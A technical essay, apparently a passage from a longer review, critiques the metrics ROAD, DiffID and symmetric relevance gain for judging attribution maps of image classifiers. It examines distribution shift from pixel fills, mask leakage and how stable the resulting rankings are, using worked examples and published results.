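The gap between the retrained and original models also varies between attribution methods. For SmoothGrad on Guided Backpropagation, with the same fill, order and share of pixels, the retrained model scored 70.47% and the original 64.82%, a gap of less than 6 points. When the test removed the least relevant half of the pixels according to SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients, the retrained model scored 81.31% and the original 80.97%. The linear fill did almost no harm in this case, perhaps because the removed pixels were mostly plain background, which is easy to estimate from its surroundings.

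If distribution shift lowered every method's score by the same number of points, it wouldn't affect the ranking. The figures give no reason to assume that the drop is equal, but they don't prove that it differs, since reliance on different evidence could also produce unequal gaps.

### Why they rejected the GAN

The GAN was GAIN (Generative Adversarial Imputation Nets). One network fills in the missing pixels, a second is trained to detect which pixels were filled in, and training them against each other improves both. Rong and colleagues tried 16 combinations of two training settings on CIFAR-10 and kept the one whose fills were closest to the original pixels.

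In the ROAD paper's example picture, with 30% of the pixels missing, the GAN's fill looked more natural than the linear one. It was also the hardest to detect for a network trained to label pixels as original or filled. The paper gives three reasons for not using the GAN: it invented features, such as new markings on a dog's body; it produced visible artefacts when 90% of the pixels were missing; and it needed resource-intensive training and tuning on each dataset. Once trained, it was about as fast as the linear fill (35 seconds against 33).

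The rank correlations suggest a further problem with the GAN, which the paper doesn't discuss as a reason against using it. Without retraining, MoRF and LeRF agreed less with each other under the GAN than under the linear fill on both datasets, and on Food-101 their correlation under the GAN was −0.44. If hiding the mask made the two orders agree, the GAN should have produced the strongest agreement.

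Rong and colleagues suggest that information leakage might cause much of the disagreement under a constant fill. This is hard to accept for the tests without retraining, because the original model was never trained on the masks. Some leakage could still occur if the holes happen to look like familiar objects, but otherwise the improvement from 0.01 to 0.58 on CIFAR-10 must have another cause, most likely a smaller distribution shift.

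### A hidden mask does not make a natural image

Rong and colleagues attribute the agreement between the tests with and without retraining to reduced distribution shift, which they credit to a fill that nearly hides the mask. As evidence that the fill hides the mask, they report that the three-layer network from the mask experiment made many more mistakes with the linear fill than with a constant one.

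However, that experiment removed pixels at random, and attribution maps often select connected patches. Inside a large patch, the linear fill leaves a noisy blur, which a network could probably detect more easily than the same number of scattered filled-in pixels.

An image might look nothing like the training data even if nobody could detect the mask. Suppose every training picture has two pixels, either both black or both white, and the two kinds are equally common in every class. A test removes one pixel at random and replaces it with the opposite colour. The result always has one black pixel and one white one, and nobody can tell which pixel is the original. This fill exactly meets both conditions for minimally revealing imputation, but it never produces a picture that could occur in the training data.

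Real images are less contrived, and a fill that copies local colours probably does reduce both problems, but the link between them has to be tested. Rong and colleagues point out that if all pixels were perfectly imputed, the image would not be out of distribution. But if "perfectly" means restoring the original values, accuracy wouldn't fall and the test would measure nothing. A useful fill has to leave out the evidence in the removed pixels and still produce a natural picture. In the paper's examples, the linear fill gets blurrier as more pixels are removed, and a classifier trained on sharp photographs may respond to the blur.

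*Smaller is Better* (2025), a paper on vehicle AI, prefers ROAD to insertion and deletion because ROAD "avoids distribution shifts caused by perturbations", though "reduces" would be closer to the evidence. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, warns that altered images may still come from a different distribution. It also reports that rankings from ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion do not usually agree.

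### Eight methods from two families

The correlations are based on only eight attribution methods. Two unrelated rankings of eight items have a correlation of about 0.74 or stronger, positive or negative, roughly one time in twenty, so a single value of 0.58 would be weak evidence of agreement. Rong and colleagues used seven removal levels, which helps, but the levels share the same images and largely the same missing pixels. Their reported standard deviations of about 0.01 measure variation across five runs with these eight methods and are little guide to how the result would change with eight others.

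VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared are also closely related. Under Hooker and colleagues' definitions, VarGrad is roughly SmoothGrad-Squared minus the square of SmoothGrad, because a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. When the noisy maps average nearly zero at a pixel, the two methods give it almost the same score.

With related methods, a high rank correlation can come from one coarse distinction. If two tests agree on which four of the eight methods are better, but order the methods within each half at random, their rank correlation will still average 0.76. The CIFAR-10 values of 0.84 and 0.94 are higher, so the tests probably agree on some finer distinctions too, but less than the figures suggest at first.

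Rankings from the two removal orders can agree more when each order uses a different fill. On CIFAR-10, the ranking from ROAD in LeRF order has a correlation of 0.58 with the ranking from ROAD in MoRF order, but 0.81 with the ranking from the old deletion test, which uses MoRF order and a constant fill. On Food-101, the corresponding correlations are −0.03 and 0.46. If agreement between the two orders were the goal, these results would favor using a different fill for each, which nobody recommends.

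A deeper problem with using retraining as the standard is that a good test of the original model should sometimes give a different result, as it should for the classifier that recognises sheep by their fleece. High agreement could mean that such cases are rare among these methods, or that both tests respond to something else the maps share, such as how scattered their top pixels are.

ROAR's experiments included a random ranking and an edge detector as controls, but ROAD's eight methods include neither. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, added a random control on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They used ROAD's fill but retrained the model, so they tested the standard Rong and colleagues used to judge ROAD, rather than ROAD itself. In their tests, every attribution method did worse than the random ranking.

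Park and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with 64 features, all of which distinguish the two classes. They took the correct direction of the difference between the classes, added increasing amounts of noise, and scored the results as if they came from different attribution methods. The scores from ROAR and the retrained version of ROAD did not separate the accurate directions from the noisy ones. A new model can learn the classes from whichever informative features remain, so the order in which the test removes them makes little difference. The original model can't adapt like this, which is a reason to skip retraining whether or not the two tests agree.

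### A comparison with known answers

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) tested ROAD more directly, using pictures in which the relevant pixels are known. The pictures showed circles, squares and triangles on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds were equally likely for every class, so only the shape could identify the class. Four kinds of network reached about 99% accuracy. The experiment then measured how closely the maps from ten attribution methods matched the true shapes, and whether ROAD gave the closer matches higher scores.

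Their version of ROAD subtracts the model's output in MoRF order from its output in LeRF order and averages the difference over four removal levels, from 20% to 80%. This version tracked the true quality of the maps better than Average Drop, an older score that multiplies the image by the map and measures the model's loss of confidence. Their score ARCC, which combines ROAD with two other measures, did even better. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts, ROAD and ARCC performed about equally. ROAD also gave low scores to three deliberately useless maps on ImageNet pictures, including one with random values.

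This supports ROAD more strongly than agreement between removal orders does, but it applies to the combined score, not to either order alone. The FunnyBirds result is not fully independent evidence, because its reference score also depends partly on removing parts of the bird and measuring the change in output.

Domeniconi and colleagues also show that ROAD depends only on how a map ranks the pixels. When they raised every value in a map to the power of 1/8, which makes faint regions look almost as important as bright ones, the score stayed at 0.71. Many of their shapes were very small, so a first removal step of 20% could remove the whole shape and a wide margin around it. At that step, a map that traces the shape exactly and one that covers it with a large blob may score about the same.

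## How DiffID subtracts deletion from insertion

ROAD is meant to make each altered image less unusual. DiffID (Difference between Insertion and Deletion) keeps a crude fill and compares two altered images, so that damage common to both should cancel out. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) introduced DiffID together with a new attribution method, Local Path Integration (LPI), and used DiffID to evaluate LPI.

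The DiffID paper rejects retraining because retraining changes the model under test. It gives two reasons for subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score instead of using either alone. The difference takes both tests into account, so it is more comprehensive. Distribution shift also occurs in both tests, so using the difference between their outputs should help to neutralise it.

### The formula, and a slip in its wording

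For an image *x* and a model output *F*, the score at a removal level δ between 0 and 1 is

ψ(*x*, δ) = *F*(Ins(*x*, 1 − δ)) − *F*(Del(*x*, δ)).

Ins(*x*, 1 − δ) is an empty canvas with the most salient share 1 − δ of the pixels inserted. Yang and colleagues define Del(*x*, δ) as the image after deleting the *least* salient share δ. They can't have computed that, because with the same fill the two images would be identical and ψ would be zero for every map and every model.

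The rest of their paper points to the opposite order. Just before the formula, they write that deleting the most salient pixels should change the output more. In their results a lower deletion score is better, which makes sense only if deletion removes the pixels that matter most. InterpretDL, an open-source toolkit for explaining models, also deletes the most salient pixels first. So Del(*x*, δ) should remove the *most* salient share δ of pixels.

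With that correction, both images keep the same number of original pixels. With ten pixels and δ = 0.3, the insertion image keeps ranks 1 to 7 and the deletion image keeps ranks 4 to 10. The insertion image is the one that LeRF removal produces, and the deletion image is the one that MoRF removal produces. For the sheep photograph from the start, this gives:

| Share of pixels removed (δ) | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
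|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for the insertion image | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Output for the deletion image | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| ψ | 0 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0 |

The area under the last row is 0.395, the same as Samek and colleagues' score from 2015, so as a quantity DiffID was not new. Yang and colleagues added the argument about distribution shift and a different fill. (Symmetric relevance gain, a later score, also subtracts one removal order from the other.)

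The score is zero at both ends because the insertion and deletion images are identical there. At δ = 0 both are the untouched photograph, and at δ = 1 both are the blank canvas. The zero at δ = 1 requires both tests to use the same canvas, so it would generally not hold with the two different fills that Petsiuk and colleagues use.

Yang and colleagues use the mean colour as the fill instead of black. They reason that black patches create sharp edges, which can themselves influence the network, and that the mean should soften them. It probably does, but Hooker and colleagues' test with random pixels showed that a mean fill is far from harmless.

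*Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) repeats the error in the definition and infers from it that the two outputs should be equal if the map ranks the pixels perfectly and there is no distribution shift. Under the printed definition, they are equal for any ranking and any amount of shift. The paper's results follow the intended definition. For example, one method has an insertion score of 0.4378, a deletion score of 0.1994 and a DiffID of 0.2384, which is the first minus the second. Anyone who coded the definition as printed would get only zeros, so the mistake is hard to miss.

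### When the shift cancels and when it doesn't

To see what the subtraction can achieve, split each output into a signal *s* and a shift effect *e*. The signal is the output the model would give if the same evidence were missing but the picture still looked natural. The shift effect is whatever the unnatural fill adds or takes away. Nobody can observe the two parts separately, but writing them down shows what the argument assumes:

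*F*(Ins) = *s*ᵢₙₛ + *e*ᵢₙₛ

*F*(Del) = *s*_del + *e*_del

ψ = (*s*ᵢₙₛ − *s*_del) + (*e*ᵢₙₛ − *e*_del)

The shift drops out if *e*ᵢₙₛ = *e*_del, that is, if the fill does the same damage to both images.

Suppose we remove half the pixels of the sheep photograph. The signals are 0.80 for the insertion image and 0.25 for the deletion image, but the grey areas lower the model's output by 0.10 for each, to 0.70 and 0.15. Because both outputs are off by the same amount, their difference is 0.55, the same as the difference between the signals.

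Now take two attribution maps for the same photograph and remove only 20% of the pixels. Map A's highest scores form one patch on the sheep, and its lowest scores are scattered across the background. Map B's highest scores are scattered over the sheep, and its lowest scores all lie in a flat area of sky. Suppose scattered holes cost 0.30 and a compact hole costs 0.05:

| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
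| Insertion image: signal | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Insertion image: shift effect | −0.30 (scattered) | −0.05 (compact) |
| Insertion image: output | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Deletion image: signal | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Deletion image: shift effect | −0.05 (compact) | −0.30 (scattered) |
| Deletion image: output | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Difference between signals | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| ψ | 0.23 | 0.51 |

Map A is the better map, but map B's score is more than twice as high. The subtraction makes the error larger, because map B leads by 0.05 on the deletion outputs and by 0.23 on the insertion outputs, and ψ adds these two errors to give 0.28.

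The figures are invented, but Wang and Wang's experiments with scattered removal give some support to the assumption behind them. If scattered removal also destroys more real evidence, part of the 0.30 would be signal.

DiffID has a better justification than the one Yang and colleagues give, but it depends on running the test over the whole range of δ. With 20% removed, the insertion image has its 20% lowest-ranked pixels filled in. With 80% removed, the deletion image keeps only those pixels and fills in the rest, so the border between original and filled pixels is the same in both images. Every insertion image matches a deletion image in this way. If the damage depended only on that border, the total damage would be the same for both curves and would cancel in the area between them, even though it would not cancel in ψ at any single δ. It would also not cancel if we took the difference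 only up to 15% removed, where Gevaert and colleagues stop their deletion tests.

The damage depends on how much output there is to lose, as well as on the border. Map A's insertion image has a signal of 0.88 and can easily lose 0.30. Its partner shows only specks of background. If the partner's signal is 0.03, it can lose at most 0.03, because a probability can't fall below zero. Deletion outputs are close to zero along much of the curve, so the insertion curve will tend to lose more.

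Subtraction also cancels the damage only if the fill lowers both outputs by the same number of points. If the fill instead halves both outputs, signals of 0.80 and 0.25 become 0.40 and 0.125, and the difference shrinks from 0.55 to 0.275. Halving every map's outputs wouldn't change the ranking, but we have no reason to expect masks of different shapes to reduce the outputs by the same proportion.

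Yang and colleagues write that their metric is "still not completely distribution shift agnostic". Others who adopted the score have tended to omit this caveat. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* describes the subtraction as "canceling out distributional biases", without qualification. Kim and colleagues write that it "neutralizes shared distributional errors", which is correct if "shared" is taken to mean that only errors common to the insertion and deletion scores cancel.

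### The ImageNet experiment

Yang and colleagues tested six rankings on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with two classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-34. Four of the attribution methods add up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, and they differ in the reference:

- Integrated Gradients (IG) starts from a black image.
- Expected Gradients (EG) starts from random training images.
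- Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI) starts from a version of the picture altered to change the network's answer.
- LPI starts from training images for which the network gives outputs similar to those for the picture in question. To find them, it sorts the training images into groups by output, nine for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34.

The fifth method, Input Gradients, uses the plain gradient at the image, and the sixth ranking is random. Yang and colleagues matched the path methods' settings to keep the comparison fair, such as by using 20 steps for IG and 20 reference images for EG and LPI.

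The table gives their AUCs, with outputs measured as a fraction of the output for the untouched image. The DiffID columns are the insertion score minus the deletion score:

| Method | VGG-16 insertion | VGG-16 deletion | VGG-16 DiffID | ResNet-34 insertion | ResNet-34 deletion | ResNet-34 DiffID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.356 | −0.001 |
| Input Gradients | 0.418 | 0.204 | 0.214 | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.312 |
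| IG | 0.425 | 0.222 | 0.203 | 0.489 | 0.425 | 0.064 |
| EG | 0.443 | 0.180 | 0.263 | 0.526 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| AGI | 0.484 | 0.184 | 0.300 | 0.531 | 0.278 | 0.253 |
| LPI | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.312 | 0.547 | 0.257 | 0.290 |

The random ranking scores almost exactly zero on both networks. This follows from how the score is defined. Reversing any ranking swaps the insertion and deletion images, which changes the sign of ψ. A random ranking is as likely as its reverse, so its average score must be zero whatever the network, the fill or the amount of shift. The result therefore doesn't prove that the shift cancels, even though random removal does a lot of damage and none of it shows up in the score. Random masks are also equally scattered in both tests, so cancellation was already expected for them.

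On VGG-16, LPI comes first with 0.312, narrowly ahead of AGI with 0.300. LPI also has the best score in both the insertion and deletion tests, so the subtraction doesn't change the winner.

The ResNet-34 columns are harder to interpret because two of the deletion scores look suspicious. The 0.175 for Input Gradients is also LPI's deletion score on VGG-16, and the 0.425 for IG is also IG's insertion score on VGG-16. If the 0.425 is right, IG is much worse than random at deletion (0.425 against 0.356) but much better at insertion, which would be strange. Taken at face value, Input Gradients beat LPI by 0.312 to 0.290, which contradicts Yang and colleagues' statement that LPI consistently outperformed the other methods.

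Copying errors seem the most likely explanation, although two coincidences are possible. Either way, Input Gradients' apparent lead is weak evidence against LPI, and the 0.064 is weak evidence against IG. The other three methods, LPI (0.290), EG (0.267) and AGI (0.253), have no such repeats. EG ranks above AGI here, the reverse of their order on VGG-16.

### Comparing with a random ranking

Another way to correct a deletion or insertion score is to ask how much better it is than the score of a random ranking. For insertion the gain is *I* − *R*, where *I* is the method's AUC and *R* is the random one. For deletion, where lower is better, it is *R* − *D*. Adding the gains gives

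(*I* − *R*) + (*R* − *D*) = *I* − *D*.

The random score cancels out, so DiffID is already the total gain over a random ranking. Subtracting a random baseline from DiffID would change nothing, because that baseline is zero.

On VGG-16, DiffID is mostly an insertion score. For all five attribution methods, deletion contributes less than a fifth of the total gain over random. IG gains 0.198 in the insertion test and only 0.005 in the deletion test, while LPI gains 0.260 and 0.052.

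The low random score may explain this. A random ranking scatters its removals, so it does well at deletion and leaves other methods little room to do better. If distribution shift causes part of that success, the random ranking is a biased baseline for each test alone, making a compact map look too good at insertion and not good enough at deletion. This particular bias cancels when the two results are added.

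The fixed zero also helps when we compare networks. LPI on VGG-16 and Input Gradients on ResNet-34 have the same insertion score, 0.487, but ResNet-34 keeps more of its output under random removal, so the gain over random is 0.260 for LPI and only 0.132 for Input Gradients. Insertion scores from different networks are hard to interpret without this correction. However, the highest DiffID score a map could reach still depends on the network and the images.

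A catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists another way to reduce the influence of distribution shift, which is to divide the fall in performance by the size of the change to the input. This would do little for maps A and B, because a compact hole and scattered holes of the same total area change the pixel values by similar amounts. Dividing by those amounts would not remove the difference between the maps.

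### The same subtraction with retraining

DiffROAR, which Shah, Jain and Netrapalli proposed in 2021, also computes a similar difference but retrains first. It trains one new model on images that keep only the highest-ranked pixels and another on images that keep only the lowest-ranked ones, and the score is the difference in their performance. Yang and colleagues describe it as an improvement on ROAR but object to its retraining, as they do to ROAR's.

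Retraining deals with the shift before the subtraction, since both new models are trained on filled images, but class information can still leak through the masks. When exactly half the pixels are removed, each mask keeps the pixels that the other removes, so both contain the same information about the class. With a constant fill, Rong and colleagues' identity gives the evaluation outcome as the sum of the feature information and the mask information, so subtracting one outcome from the other removes the mask information exactly. At other removal levels, the masks no longer mirror each other in this way and can contain different amounts of class information.

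Even when the cancellation is exact, the score can be wrong. In the example where the class is the side of the picture that the object is on, suppose the object fills one half and the attribution map highlights it perfectly. A model retrained on the highlighted halves classifies every picture correctly, and so does one retrained on the background halves, because the position of the grey half identifies the class. The difference in accuracy is zero, so the perfect map scores no better than a random one.

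The original model can't use the position of the grey area. If the fill does no other damage, the model recognises the object in every insertion image (100% accuracy) and has to guess on the deletion images (50%). A version of DiffID based on accuracy therefore gives the map 50 points. Here avoiding retraining matters more than the subtraction.

### How researchers use DiffID in 2026

Papers about path-based attribution now routinely report DiffID. Kim and colleagues use it to rank eight methods on three datasets (pet breeds, flowers and ImageNet), with three classifiers for each. Their own method, MA-GIG, builds its path from a generative model's images so that the gradients come from more plausible pictures. It has the highest DiffID in eight of the nine comparisons.

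The fixed zero makes the flower results easier to interpret. With a ResNet18, the methods IG2 and AGI have insertion scores of 0.1713 and 0.1569, which are hard to judge alone. Their DiffIDs are 0.0193 and 0.0136, hardly better than a random ranking. On pet photographs with the same type of network, IG2 has the second-highest DiffID of the eight methods.

Some of the margins are very small. Yang and colleagues averaged over 50,000 images, while Kim and colleagues used the first 500 ImageNet validation images, 500 flower pictures and 370 held-out pet pictures. In one comparison on the pet pictures, MA-GIG leads IG2 by 0.0036. If the score of a single picture changed from 0 to 1, the average over all 370 would move by 0.0027.

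Differences in how researchers run a method can be larger than the differences between methods. Guided Integrated Gradients, a variant of IG that MA-GIG builds on, scores 0.5556 on pet photographs with VGG-16 in Kim and colleagues' results, but 0.4709 in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. Plain IG scores 0.5255 and 0.5258, so the classifier and the pictures were probably much the same, and the settings for the guided version presumably weren't. The gap of 0.085 is more than twice MA-GIG's lead over that method, which is 0.036. (Several other figures agree to four decimal places for a network that one paper labels InceptionV1 and the other InceptionV3, so one of the labels is probably wrong.)

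Kim, Lee and Choi (2026), in *Diffusion Integrated Gradients*, train a diffusion model, which generates data from noise step by step, to produce the integration paths. They report that the result matches or beats existing path methods. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists its DiffID as 42.98% on 500 randomly chosen pictures from Mini-ImageNet and 63.68% on a validation set of pet photographs, or 0.4298 and 0.6368 on the scale used above. MA-GIG's ImageNet scores of 0.2707 to 0.3280 come from different pictures, so the higher score of 0.4298 doesn't show that the newer method is better.

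The spectral paper also gives an example of DiffID and insertion disagreeing. Its method, SIG, adds the coarse structure of the picture before the fine detail as it moves along the path. On pet photographs with a ResNet18, SIG has a marginally better insertion score (0.6237) than Blur Integrated Gradients (0.6228), which moves from a blurred picture to the sharp one. But SIG's deletion score is worse, 0.1027 against 0.0766, so the blur method has the better DiffID score, 0.5462 against 0.5210.

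On ImageNet, SIG has the highest DiffID on all three classifiers (0.3422, 0.3736 and 0.3784), and the blur method is second. The paper also runs ROAD and reports a gap score based on the MoRF and LeRF results. SIG again comes first on all three classifiers (0.2673, 0.3011 and 0.3104), with the blur method second. The top two places stay the same when ROAD's fill replaces the mean colour, which is some evidence that the crude fill didn't decide them, although both scores could still favour the same shape of mask.

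## A test of forty fill-in strategies and of scoring both removal orders together

Not every ranking is as stable under a change of fill as the spectral paper's top two places. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, ranked three attribution methods using two fills and both removal orders:

| Place | Training-image fill, MoRF | Training-image fill, LeRF | Diffusion fill, MoRF | Diffusion fill, LeRF |
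|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated Gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated Gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Saliency | Saliency | LRP |
| 3 | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Saliency |

LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) traces the output back through the network's layers, and Saliency uses the size of the gradient at each pixel. The training-image fill pastes in content from a random training photograph, while the diffusion fill generates new content to match the surroundings. Changing either the fill or the removal order moves Integrated Gradients from one end of the ranking to the other, and changing both returns it to the original end.

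Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) give a similar example on MNIST in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. Changing the fill from random noise to a blur, both common choices, moved LRP from last of three methods to first.

### The forty setups

Blücher and colleagues divided each image into patches, known as superpixels, and averaged the attribution scores within each patch. They then removed whole patches instead of single pixels. Their 40 setups combine four patch counts (25, 100, 500 and 5,000 per image), two networks and five fills:

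- the mean colour of the dataset;
- content from a random training image;
- a single colour drawn from the picture itself (the histogram fill);
- cv2, a standard inpainting routine that extends the surrounding pixels into the hole;
- a diffusion model.

Both networks are ResNet50s, but one was trained with a more elaborate procedure that used heavily altered images. The test used 100 random ImageNet images, a random ranking and six attribution methods: LRP, Saliency, Integrated Gradients, versions of the last two that average over noisy copies of the image, and the gradient multiplied by the input.

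The 40 setups gave 17 different rankings in MoRF order and 23 in LeRF order. The most common ranking was the same for both orders, with LRP first and the two Saliency methods next. Still, anyone who wanted to promote a particular method could look for a setup that favoured it.

### What the R-OMS score measures

To sort the setups, Blücher and colleagues calculate a Reference-Out-of-Model-Scope score, or R-OMS:

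1. Fill in a random share of an image's patches.
2. Record the probability that the model gives to the image's original class.
3. Repeat this for shares from 0% to 100% and take the AUC.
4. Average the result over random removal orders.

R-OMS is the AUC of a random ranking, the quantity *R* that cancelled out of DiffID, so calculating it requires no attribution map. Despite the name, a high score is supposed to mean that the altered images are *within* the model's scope and that the model's outputs are reliable.

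The choice of fill had the largest effect on R-OMS, with a typical spread of 0.188. The number of patches came next with 0.074, followed by the network with 0.055 and the shape of the patches with 0.037.

Blücher and colleagues chose this score because it measures how the model reacts to a filled-in picture, not how far the picture is from the training data. Pictures with mean-coloured patches, for example, look equally unnatural whichever network receives them. But the ResNet50 with the more elaborate training still predicted the original class when much of the picture was missing, while the standard one did much worse. The training-image fill uses patches from real photographs, yet the model's output falls steeply. Blücher and colleagues think the contradictory content disrupts the model's prediction.

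A high R-OMS can have more than one cause, though. If a faulty fill put the original pixels back, the model's output would never fall, and R-OMS would be as high as possible even though the test had removed nothing. A fill that leaves some evidence behind, or adds new evidence for the same class, gets part of the same benefit, and a patch with a revealing outline can have a similar effect. When the patches followed the shapes of objects, R-OMS rose for the mean, histogram and training-image fills, which Blücher and colleagues relate to leakage through the mask.

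*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) measures distribution shift and removal of information separately. It measures distribution shift as the distance between an altered image and its nearest training example in the network's internal representation, and removal of information as the drop in the network's raw class scores. None of the existing fills tested did well on both. The paper counts a large drop in the scores as a success, because the fill has removed information, whereas a large drop in the output lowers R-OMS and makes the fill look unreliable. Without a separate measure of distribution shift, we can't tell which interpretation is right.

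R-OMS helped predict which setups would agree. Blücher and colleagues measured how closely each setup's ranking matched the most frequent one, giving more weight to the top places. This agreement had a correlation with R-OMS of 0.79 in MoRF order and 0.45 in LeRF order, while sorting the setups at random typically gave values within 0.16 of zero. The model's highest probability for *any* class was a poorer guide (0.59 and 0.11), partly because a fill can introduce a different object to which the model assigns a high probability. But the most frequent ranking is a majority vote among the 40 setups, and different fills could have produced a different majority.

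### Why the better removal order depends on the fill

Suppose that a crude fill does so much damage that a random ranking has an AUC of only 0.15. In MoRF order a good map should score lower than that, but it can't go below 0, so it can beat the random ranking by at most 0.15. In LeRF order it should score higher, and it has up to 0.85 of room. With a realistic fill, random removal does less harm and the balance changes:

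| Fill | Random AUC (R-OMS) | Largest possible gain, MoRF | Largest possible gain, LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Realistic | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

This is why LeRF separates attribution methods better with a crude fill and MoRF does so with a realistic one. Blücher and colleagues confirmed the pattern by measuring the average distance between the methods' curves. As R-OMS rose, this distance grew in MoRF order (correlation 0.88) and shrank in LeRF order (−0.92).

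MoRF is the more useful order because it is most informative when the altered images seem most reliable, while LeRF is most informative when they seem least reliable. A wide gap between LeRF curves under a crude fill could therefore come partly from differences in how much the masks damage the images. Under the crudest fills, the random ranking beat established attribution methods in both orders.

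### The symmetric relevance gain

Blücher and colleagues add the two gains over the random ranking. If *M* is a map's AUC in MoRF order, *L* is its AUC in LeRF order and *R* is the random AUC, the symmetric relevance gain is

SRG = (*R* − *M*) + (*L* − *R*) = *L* − *M*.

(Their preprint marks a high *M* and a low *L* as good where it first defines them, but its figures and later formulas use the opposite and correct directions.)

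With the same fill, SRG is the same quantity as DiffID. The differences are in how the two papers use it and justify it:

| | DiffID | SRG |
|---|---|---|
| First term | Insertion AUC | LeRF AUC |
| Term subtracted | Deletion AUC | MoRF AUC |
| Units removed | Pixels | Patches |
| Fill | Mean colour | Any of five |
| Output | Share of the untouched image's output | Probability of the original class |
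| Average for a random ranking | 0 | 0 |
| Reason for subtracting | Shared damage should cancel | The random AUC cancels |

Blücher and colleagues credit Samek and colleagues with a similar measure and say nobody had adopted it since. But Yang and colleagues had already published DiffID, and *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (2023) also reports the area between insertion and deletion curves.

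The justification for SRG assumes less than DiffID's, because it doesn't require the shift to damage both images equally. Blücher and colleagues argue that the score no longer depends on the fill, because its maximum is always 1. But a map can reach 1 only if one patch alone is enough for the model and the model fails as soon as that patch is removed. Few images are like that, and how close a real map can come to 1 still depends on the fill.

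### Seven rankings instead of seventeen

Across the same 40 setups, SRG gave only 7 different rankings. These differed in how they ordered neighbouring methods low in the ranking, whereas the rankings from either removal order alone also differed in the top places.

The SRG scores were also steadier. Across the setups, LRP's gain over random had a variance of 0.0110 in MoRF order and 0.0128 in LeRF order, but its SRG, the sum of the two gains, had a variance of only 0.0005. The standard deviations are about 0.10, 0.11 and 0.02. This implies a correlation of about −0.98 between the two gains. LRP's MoRF and LeRF curves therefore moved up and down together as the setup changed, while the random curve moved between them. Each gain depends on the position of the random curve, which cancels out in the sum.

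The patch counts provide some evidence that SRG's stability isn't just due to the fills sharing a bias toward one mask shape. The mean, histogram and training-image fills did less damage with a few large patches, while cv2 and diffusion did less with many small ones. This matches the earlier suspicion that ROAD's fill, which also works from neighbouring pixels, reverses the bias of a constant fill. If mask shape determined the SRG ranking, we would expect these two groups of fills to produce rankings that differed more than they did.

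### Stable rankings can be wrong

Consistency rules out some errors, but it doesn't prove that a ranking is correct. For example, if we scored each attribution method by the number of letters in its name, all 40 setups would give the same ranking. This score would be more consistent than SRG, but it wouldn't measure faithfulness.

Sometimes a correct ranking should change with the fill. Take a model that adds 3 times the brightness of pixel A to 2 times the brightness of pixel B. In one picture A is 0.6 and B is 0.8, so the output is 3.4. The table shows how far the output falls when we replace one pixel:

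| Fill | Fall after replacing A | Fall after replacing B | More important pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1.8 | 1.6 | A |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.3 | 0.6 | B |

This model follows the same simple rule for every input, so distribution shift plays no part. The black fill measures how much each pixel adds compared with black, and the grey fill measures how much it adds compared with grey. SRG correctly rates the map that ranks A first as better under black and the map that ranks B first as better under grey. A score that gave the same ranking for both fills would be wrong for one of them.

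Picard and colleagues prove a more general result for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the products. If the fill is zero, the best methods for deletion include Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input. If the fill adds random noise, the best are Saliency and SmoothGrad. In each case the same methods are also best for insertion, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't remove the dependence on the fill.

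Blücher and colleagues' results on a real network show that SRG depends on the fill when the attribution methods have fills of their own. The six methods in the 40-setup experiment don't fill in patches, but Blücher and colleagues also tested Shapley values, which do. These score a patch by the average change in the output when it is added to many different sets of other patches. When the SRG test used cv2, Shapley values computed with cv2 beat those computed with the mean colour by 0.070. When the test used the mean colour, the mean-colour version won by 0.044.

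They find it reassuring that even the mismatched version had an SRG of 0.40 under cv2, higher than LRP's 0.35. This supports the broad conclusion that Shapley values did well in this test, but it doesn't show which version is more faithful.

Picard and colleagues also repeated the SRG test with more fills and a different, larger set of attribution methods, and found that the rankings were not entirely stable. The drop from 17 or 23 rankings to 7 may therefore depend partly on which methods Blücher and colleagues included.

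An attribution method may also be more faithful to one of the two networks than to the other, so the correct ranking could differ between them. Some of the disagreement among the 40 setups would then reflect a real difference between the networks, and a score that removed all of it would hide that difference.

The two removal orders can also legitimately favour different rankings. Blücher and colleagues justify weighting them equally by citing a proof that both have the same best ranking when a model simply adds up the contributions of its features, which image classifiers don't do. Suppose a network recognises a sheep from either the fleece and legs together or the face and ears together. To make it fail quickly, a MoRF test should first remove one feature from each pair, such as the fleece and the face. To keep it working for as long as possible, a LeRF test should leave a complete pair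 until last, such as the fleece and legs. These tests require different rankings, and SRG gives every ranking of the four features a score of zero.

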